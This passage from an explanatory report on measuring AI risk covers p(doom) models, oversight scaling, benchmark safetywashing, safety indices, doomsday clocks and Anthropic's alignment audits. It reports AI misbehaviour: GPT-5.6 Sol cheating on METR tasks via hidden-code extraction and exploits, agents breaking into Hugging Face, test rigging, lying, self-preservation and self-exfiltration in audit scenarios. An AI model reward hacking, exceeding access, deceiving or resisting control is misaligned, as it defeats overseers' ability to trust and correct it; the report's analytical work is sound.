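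Some of the researchers also complained that Apart had misread them. It had listed Rohin Shah at 30% for AGI trained by debate. He replied that he had meant one specific piece of code, in a story that ignored two major reasons for optimism, and that his figure for debate in general might be 10%. Another researcher objected to an entry of 50%. The original comment had given at least a 50% chance that one particular training run would produce an AGI that wanted a catastrophe, though the AGI might fail to cause one. This researcher would pick 90% for an overall p(doom). In a list of 24, changing one entry from 30% to 10% lowers the mean by 0.8 points and changing another from 50% to 90% raises it by 1.7, so the decimal places in 28.73% are meaningless.

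### Carlsmith's six steps

Apart's model represents the danger as a single number taken from other people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened. He is concerned with what he calls APS systems, which make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

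| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
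| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Faster AI progress probably wasn't the only reason. Even if people were certain to have both the ability and the incentive to build APS systems, the other four steps in the table would give only 9.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about at least one of those four.

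Alignment research acts mainly on the third row. A discovery that cut the 40% to 20% would halve the total, to 2.6%. But Carlsmith had already allowed for the progress that researchers might make over fifty years. Even though his forecast is divided into steps, alignment research would change the total only if it went better or worse than he expected.

The halving would also be hard to notice. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which arguments he has in mind. When he enters low and high values for every step, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%. He calls the 5% a lower bound because AI systems could take power even if some of the six steps were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

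Anyone who builds a chain like this must also decide how to divide it into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar material with a different set of claims, including a separate one that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith tested his own divisions by merging the six steps into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only weak support, because he was used to the six steps and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

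### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, ask what would have to prevent a catastrophe. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
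- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying it.

Humanity is lost only if all four fail. The philosophers therefore multiply the chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have already failed. They work through several imaginary forecasters, who give each layer these chances of success:

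| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival. The strong optimist's chance of survival is 99.99%, less than three times the pessimist's 34.4%. The table shows how much confidence a very low p(doom) requires. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of success must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to keep p(doom) below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think the problems facing each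 layer make the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable, and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%.

Their 5% is similar to Carlsmith's estimate but covers a different period and different outcomes. It covers the next few thousand years and includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives, but not a mere loss of political control to AI. Carlsmith's covers the period to 2070 and counts any permanent loss of power that ruins humanity's prospects.

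The layers can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the four layers have a 10%, 40%, 50% and 40% chance of success, p(doom) is 16.2%. Better oversight raises the fourth layer's chance to 50%, but by preventing alarming accidents it lowers the chance of a ban, the second layer, from 40% to 20%. P(doom) then rises to 18%. A progress report that covered only oversight would miss this rise. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents do harm and any one of them may do little to bring about a ban. They suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may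 be a better guide to decisions than a single overall figure.

### Whether people can multiply stages reliably

Some of the people most worried about AI distrust such chains, and Yudkowsky named their complaint the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his main example, which came from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver wrote that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination and had at best a 50% chance at each, so his overall chance was at most 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump's early victories were evidence that he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, and therefore more likely to pass the remaining stages too.

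Multiplying the probabilities of several stages gives the probability that they all happen, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. Yudkowsky objects to the numbers that people put in. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his list of errors: people don't revise the probabilities of later stages far enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything seem unlikely. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that the method gives systematically low answers for events such as an AI takeover.

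Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's staged estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In defending the method, Kaufman admits that it is hard to absorb an imagined surprise as fully as a real one, but thinks that working in stages still forces people to consider what has to go right. He points out that businesses estimate each step towards a purchase to predict how many potential customers will complete them all, and that this works better than a single overall guess. However, businesses can count how many people completed each step last month, and nobody has such counts for Carlsmith's steps.

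The argument flared up again when the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe, each with a probability that assumed the others had failed:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- More sophisticated alignment methods work (70%).
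- A near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60%).
- The systems prove unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that this estimate makes all three errors. Harms quotes Bentham's Bulldog, who had anticipated this criticism. Bentham's Bulldog said that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed, and that people also make mistakes by forgetting to multiply probabilities when an argument depends on many claims.

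A simple model shows how much p(doom) depends on whether Bentham's Bulldog adjusted enough for the failure of earlier methods. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and the more sophisticated methods each have a 90% chance of working. Otherwise it is hard, and each has a 10% chance. Before anyone has tried either, both have a 70% chance of success. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that the other methods work drops to 30%. Replacing the second 70% in his calculation with 30% raises p(doom) from 2.6% to 6%. He could answer that his 70% already allows for this, but then he would need to explain why the two approaches would fail for largely different reasons.

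Small errors compound as well. P(doom) is 7.2% if all five of his probabilities of escape are ten points too high, and 0.7% if they are all ten points too low. Random errors would partly cancel out, but someone who is generally too hopeful or too gloomy will tend to err in the same direction each time.

Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. People could misuse an obedient superintelligence, a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if most systems were aligned, or people could gradually lose power through competition. The first is excluded partly by definition, since Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate figure of about 8% for other ways AI might be used to destroy or disempower humanity. By his estimates, then, the 2.6% leaves out most of the risk from AI.

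Dividing a risk into stages can exaggerate it as easily as understate it. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, simply because 99% feels reasonable for a distant year. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then only 37%, which means a 63% chance of doom. People commonly give middling probabilities to each stage, and this makes any outcome that requires every stage look unlikely. In the chains of Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues, and Bentham's Bulldog, that outcome is catastrophe, so if these authors share this habit, their estimates of the risk will be too low.

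Even two people who discuss the stages directly can misunderstand each other. Bentham's Bulldog called ordinary training reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour. Harms checked his paraphrase of the stages with Bentham's Bulldog, then argued at length that this technique could not produce alignment. A reader later pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably used the name as shorthand for current methods in general, and Harms admitted that much of his argument might then fail. He would also have misunderstood which question the 70% answered.

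The most useful part of the estimate for measuring alignment is the 9% chance Bentham's Bulldog gives that both ordinary training and better methods fail. The 2.6% also depends on whether governments act and whether AI could win a conflict, so a treaty could lower it in a year when alignment research achieved nothing. Harms thinks it is a mistake to call p(doom) low because people might stop before building superintelligence, and sees this as an example of why a single vague number is a bad summary. He separates the chance that anyone will build superintelligence from the danger if someone does.

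### The Compton constant

Engineers in some industries calculate their risks from tests and physical theory, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that includes the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI developers to do the same. The group's paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that artificial superintelligence escapes human control. It mainly studies how a weaker AI's chance of successfully overseeing a stronger one depends on their abilities, and it suggests that researchers could estimate the constant with more realistic versions of its tests.

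The name comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a story that Engels and colleagues call apocryphal, the physicist Arthur Compton and others put the chance below three in 100,000, so Compton supported the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. The Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* traces the story to Compton's 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck. The figure is uncertain. dev.ua's *Thermonuclear safety measures*, which relays the Guardian's account, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about ninety times smaller.

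Physicists could at least start from measurements of how nuclei react and how quickly hot gas loses energy, but calculations of this kind can still go wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Their calculation therefore left out a route to the outcome, as an incomplete list of stages does.

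AI researchers have no comparable theory, so their estimates of the Compton constant vary widely. Engels and colleagues report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible, Dario Amodei puts it at 10% to 20%, and Hinton thinks it is high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. According to the Guardian article, Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Despite its name, the constant also depends on which system people build and how they supervise it.

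Engels and colleagues add that the danger may recur. If people run the same risk, p, at regular intervals of length τ, they can calculate how long it takes for their chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. The group calls this time the control half-life:

half-life = τ × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The half-life is 69 years if an occasion with a 1% risk arises once a year, and 17 years if it arises four times a year. Governments could therefore lengthen the half-life by making such occasions rarer, even if alignment did not improve.

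The formula assumes that everyone knows p. Suppose instead that p is equally likely to be zero or 20%, averaging 10%. Entering 10% gives humanity a 35% chance of getting through ten occasions. The correct answer is 55%, the average of a 100% chance if p is zero and an 11% chance if p is 20%. Each safe occasion would also be evidence for the lower value, as long as the systems and their supervision stayed the same.

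### Replacing opinions with evidence

Almost every input to these models is an opinion, but evidence could improve some of them. A commenter on Apart's post suggested basing the solution date on how long similar research has taken, which could be found by checking what became of old government research grants. The commenter warned that one grant is more like one sub-question of alignment than the whole field. Apart said it was already planning to look at how long mathematicians take to solve open problems. These records could replace a guess with a range of real durations, although someone would still have to judge which problems resemble alignment.

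| Input | Evidence that could inform it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a solution | How long comparable research took | Whether alignment is comparable |
| Whether people can build APS systems | Trends in what AI systems can do | Whether the trends will continue |
| Chance that oversight works | Tests in which people know the right answer | Whether the results hold for much stronger systems |
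| How often the risk recurs | Counts of new systems and their uses | Which of them could cause a catastrophe |
| Chance that a solution leads to flourishing | Expert panels of the kind Apart proposed | Nearly all of it |

Early evidence about the later steps is hard to interpret. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they gained access that nobody intended them to have, which is part of what Carlsmith's fourth step describes. But the step also requires a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and the agents did far less than that, so it has not happened. The incident could lead a forecaster to expect worse failures later, or to expect fewer because it gave people an early warning.

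The main advantage of these models over a bare p(doom) is that they show which belief has changed. If Dalrymple had divided his estimate into stages both before and after January 2026, readers could have seen how much of the fall came from alignment and how much from his confidence in oversight.

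## Benchmarks, composite indices and clocks

Benchmarks measure AI models that already exist, so their scores depend less on opinion than a calculated p(doom) does. But a higher score is harder to interpret. A model that becomes more capable overall will also do better on many safety tests, even if its developer has done no new safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

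### How capability enters a safety score

Ren and colleagues first needed one number for each model's general ability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They converted each result into a number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they added the results together using weights:

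capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's standardised result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This one score captured about 71% of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

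The researchers then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if both rankings put the models in the same order, −100% if one reverses the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues arranged every scale so that a higher score meant a safer model, and they called correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

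| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
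| GCG | It resists attacks that use computer-generated text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Many also tracked the computing power used in training, and for TruthfulQA that correlation was 83.1%. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then advertise the new model as more truthful. Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind made a similar mistake with BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions have a clear answer in the text, and the test's creators included them only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation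 with capability, but the company reported them as a measure of safety.

Capability can also enter through the scoring formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Researchers often use the Brier score to measure calibration, and a lower Brier score is better. But the score is the sum of two terms, and only the first concerns calibration:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

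This simple version applies to a model that always states the same confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Another is always 100% confident but is right only 90% of the time:

First model: 0² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Second model: 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10

The overconfident model gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the calibration term had a 20.1% correlation.

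A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. The companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case both scores would rise together for different reasons. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found a 69.7% correlation between TruthfulQA and capability even among base models, which haven't yet had the extra training that turns them into chat assistants.

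The study's age is a bigger limitation. Its models date from 2024 or earlier and range from tiny to large, so its correlations are weak evidence about two of today's best models that are almost equally capable. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the check as training techniques change.

### Whether better models are safer anyway

Some safety properties improve with capability. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers by mistake, which benefits patients even if nobody intended it as safety work. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and tracks capability, they expect later models to do better on it. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models alone won't solve.

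They also argue that overall risk doesn't necessarily fall. The models that avoided the most misconceptions also tended to know the most about biological weapons, so they could do more harm if misused. Whether people are safer on balance depends on how much harm each change prevents or causes, which benchmark scores don't measure.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had already argued that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities. One way to measure this is to compare a model's safety score with the score its capability would predict. Suppose that among earlier models, each extra point of capability came with five extra points on a safety benchmark. A new model is two points more capable than its predecessor and scores 12 points higher on safety. Its capability accounts for ten of those points, so the other two may be due to safety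 work. Users benefit from all 12 points, but a funder assessing safety research should look at the two.

Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep making such corrections. Researchers studying image recognition on corrupted pictures once proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. Benchmarks that exclude capability by design would be more dependable. Even then, a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

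The benchmarks that Ren and colleagues classed as tests of alignment are a poor guide to what a model is trying to do. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena (a website where users vote between two models' answers) measure which answers people like, and people tend to like clever ones. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, which even a badly misaligned model might do well. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test are better guides because, like automated audits, they test what a model does. More capable models tended to do worse on both.

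### Weights, averages and scales

An index that covers several tests needs a rule for combining their scores, and the choice of rule can change which developer ranks first. Suppose developer A's model scores 90 for honesty and 30 for resistance to misuse, while developer B's scores 60 and 55.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 57.5 |
| 40% honesty, 60% resistance to misuse | 54 | 57 |
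| Geometric mean | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Lower of the two scores | 30 | 55 |

A leads with equal weights, but B leads if the weight on honesty falls below about 45%. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much on the weight, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

The geometric mean, here the square root of the two scores' product, gives both tests the same importance but penalises uneven results. To make up for losing a point on misuse, A would need to gain one point on honesty under an ordinary average, but about three under the geometric mean. The choice depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An honest model that will help anyone build a weapon is still dangerous, which is a good reason to avoid an ordinary average here.

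An average can also improve while something important gets worse. If a new model gains 20 points on TruthfulQA and 20 on ETHICS but loses 10 on the sycophancy test, its average across the three tests rises by 10 points. Kaplan and Garrick warned that an analyst loses information by reducing a list of risks to one total, and the same is true of averaging benchmark scores.

The scale matters even when everyone agrees on the weights. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines", where a success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three:

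number of nines = −log₁₀(1 − success rate)

Suppose developer C's model refuses 99.9% of requests for help with weapons and 90% of requests for help with fraud, while developer D's model refuses 99% and 95%. With equal weights, D has the better average percentage, 97% against about 95%, because its five-point lead on fraud outweighs C's 0.9-point lead on weapons. Counted in nines, C has the better average, two against about 1.65. C lets through a tenth as many weapons requests as D, which counts for more on this scale than D letting through half as many fraud requests as C. If a single failure could be catastrophic, nines are the better scale, because each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely.

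### How a scoring rule can decide a value

Even the result of one test can depend on a choice that the headline number doesn't show. METR (2026) had to make such a choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

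| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The Decoder notes that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol can come out below or far above it depending on the rule. The estimates are also unstable because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

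Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do within the rules, but counting it as failure, as is usual, may understate its ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as failure also mixes capability with alignment, because this kind of cheating is reward hacking, an alignment problem, but appears in the time horizon only as lower capability. Training a model to stop cheating could therefore raise its time horizon even if the model learned no new skills.

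METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR also found the model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. An index that awarded points for fewer known incidents could therefore rise as the danger grew.

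### The AI Safety Index

Some indices grade companies instead of models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on six domains of safety. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, research, news reports and a survey of the companies. Each expert then gave the companies a letter grade in the domains closest to their field, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get each company's domain scores, then averaged those six scores to get its overall score.

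| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models in internal use, its own technical safety research and its support for outside research. The experts judged the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They also objected to strategies based on interpreting models or reading their reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

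These grades describe how well companies are preparing for much more powerful systems, so Anthropic's D+ doesn't contradict its good audit results. No one can convert a D+ into a probability of catastrophe, either.

The overall grade makes the leading companies look better prepared for extreme risks than the experts think they are. Existential safety counts for only one sixth of it, the same as information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+. If existential safety counted for half and the other five domains split the rest equally, Anthropic's overall grade would fall from C+ to C, and Meta's from D+ to D or D−. Small differences in the ranking mean very little. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, but averaging their published domain letters puts Alibaba Cloud ahead, by 0.68 to 0.57. These averages are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores and the scorecard doesn't give the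 exact score for each domain.

The institute publishes its evidence for each indicator, along with the companies' survey answers, so outsiders can check it. It is much harder to tell why a grade changed. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the minimum for a C+. The institute kept 35 indicators from that edition and added one on safety incidents and one on military use. One expert also joined the panel. OpenAI may have done worse on the old indicators, done badly on the new ones, or been graded by a stricter panel. Readers can't tell which, because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential and the experts choose their own weights.

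The grades for existential safety have hardly changed. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in this domain in the previous edition too. A company could have made real progress without its letter grade changing.

The institute also relies heavily on what companies disclose. It admits that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices secret, and that it can't verify most of what companies say about themselves. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond to its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company can improve its grade a little just by responding. Because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the grades don't account for the Hugging Face break-in.

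The institute says it aims to pressure companies by making their practices visible and comparable. The index suits that purpose well, since a company can see which practices the experts criticised and change them. It is less suited to measuring progress on alignment, because most of its indicators concern policies, transparency and governance, which can improve even when researchers learn nothing new about alignment.

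### Two clocks

The best-known single figure for danger to humanity is the time on the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by Manhattan Project scientists, created the clock in 1947 to warn of nuclear war. IMD, a Swiss business school, borrowed the idea for AI, as it explains in *AI Safety Clock*. A time closer to midnight means greater danger on both clocks, but midnight stands for something different on each.

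| | Doomsday Clock | AI Safety Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The Bulletin's Science and Security Board | Researchers at IMD |
| What midnight means | People have made Earth uninhabitable | AGI outside human control becomes dangerous to humanity |
| First setting | 7 minutes to midnight, 1947 | 29 minutes to midnight, September 2024 |
| Setting in early 2026 | 85 seconds to midnight | 18 minutes to midnight |

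Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, who died in 1973, set the Doomsday Clock for its first quarter of a century, according to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026). The Science and Security Board took over in 2008. Its members reconsider the setting each year and consult other specialists and the Bulletin's sponsors, who include eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 they moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been.

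The board gives reasons for moving the clock, but they don't determine how many seconds it should move. A reader can check that a nuclear arms treaty was about to expire or that 2025 was unusually hot, but not why these facts justified moving the clock four seconds instead of two or ten. The seconds also have no fixed meaning. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, twelve times as far away as in 2026, but that doesn't mean catastrophe has become twelve times as likely. When the board moved the clock by one second in 2025, it asked people to take even that as a sign of "extreme danger", as The Independent's *Doomsday clock time* reports.

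AI is only one of the dangers that the clock reflects. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) lists nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial organisms among the others. The board's main worries about AI were its use by armed forces and its power to spread disinformation, and a perfectly aligned model could contribute to both. The clock could therefore move closer to midnight in a year when alignment research made a great advance.

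The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports that some critics call the clock a stunt based on subjective assessments, while others fear that people will stop listening to repeated warnings. The Bulletin doesn't present the clock as a definitive measure, and Rogers (2026), in *Doomsday Clock 2026*, says its purpose is to start conversations about difficult subjects. She quotes the climate scientist Michael Mann, who called it "an imperfect metaphor" because it combines risks that differ in kind and timescale, but still thought it an important reminder of how fragile human life is.

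IMD describes its method as more systematic. It tracks how well AI systems reason, how independently they act, and how much they can do in the physical world. It also considers regulation and companies' safety policies, which can move the clock back. A dashboard collects information from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and the researchers combine this with expert opinion to set the clock.

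By September 2025 the clock had moved nine minutes in a year, including a four-minute jump that IMD (2025) called its largest so far. IMD (2026) announced a further two-minute move in March. Its reasons included the release of four leading models within 25 days, the spread of AI agents through businesses and the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards. At its average pace since launch, the clock would reach midnight in the second half of 2028, but that pace could change, and IMD says it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AGI.

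An increase in capability can look like progress on safety on many of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied, but like a setback on IMD's AI Safety Clock. A much more capable model will probably score higher on TruthfulQA, and its release can also move the clock towards midnight. Both numbers may be changing because of the same increase in capability, and neither measures whether the model has become better aligned for its level of ability.

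Outsiders can't recalculate the setting of IMD's clock, because the dashboard is proprietary and the final step is a judgement. In March IMD named several developments to watch for, including AI agents that operate continuously across organisations with little human oversight, and models that plan further ahead or coordinate with other AI systems. It didn't say what evidence would show that these had happened or how many minutes each would move the clock. If it published both in advance, readers could at least check whether the next move followed IMD's own rules.

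## Alignment scores of released models and the incident record

Most of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined consist of fixed questions. An automated audit instead gives the model a chance to misbehave and grades what it does. Anthropic has published audit results for its Claude models since May 2025, so readers can now compare more than a year of scores with what the models did in practice.

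### How an automated audit works

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the version it used in April 2026:

1. Researchers write about 1,150 short scenario descriptions. Some involve a user who wants help with a crime, some give the model a chance to do harm on its own initiative, and some are ordinary requests.
2. An investigator model turns each description into a simulated situation. It can write the tested model's instructions, play the user, invent tools and the results they return, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the tested model works on a real but isolated computer.
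3. The tested model responds. One session can contain dozens of separate conversations.
4. A judge model reviews the session and scores it on several dozen measures, such as deception, flattery and reckless use of tools.
5. Researchers average the scores over about 2,300 sessions, two for each description. The scale goes up to 10, and for harmful behaviour a lower score is better.

In one scenario in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the investigator leads the tested model through a dialogue about the foundations of ethics until it concludes that it should copy itself to an unauthorised server. The investigator has to give the model tools to do this without drawing attention to them too early.

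The headline measure, "misaligned behavior", combines helping people who want to do harm with doing harm unprompted, so a model can improve its score by reducing only one of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the clearest difference between Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was that the newer model cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often. In extreme scenarios, Opus 4.1 still sometimes acted to preserve itself or leaked evidence of wrongdoing.

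An average also hides how bad the worst sessions were. Suppose model A scores 1 in 98 of 100 sessions and 10 in the other two, while model B scores 1 in 82 sessions and 2 in the other 18. Both average 1.18, even though model A did something extreme twice and model B had only minor faults.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says he trusts the audit more than any other alignment metric because it has helped his team choose fixes and because its results agree with those of fixed tests and with users' impressions. He still calls it "very imperfect", partly because much of the grading is subjective. Anthropic's researchers spot-check the judge's scores by hand and spent dozens of hours reading transcripts for Sonnet 4.5 alone.

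### The scores since May 2025

Leike was worried in early 2025 because companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged the tests for its own code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike wrote an internal Anthropic memo about this, but he says it "didn't age well" because the next models improved.

| Model | Date | Scenarios | Judge | Reported change |
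|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 207 | Sonnet 3.7 | Starting point |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 290 | Opus 4 | 25% less cooperation with serious misuse than Opus 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | About 400 | Opus 4.1 | Over 50% less misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 600 | Sonnet 4.5 | Over 60% less misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.1 |
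| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 1,150 | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Less than half as much deception as Opus 4.6 |

Later changes were smaller and went in both directions. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had a similar profile to Mythos Preview and, in its next card, that Mythos 5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview. In July it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as a slight step back from Opus 5.

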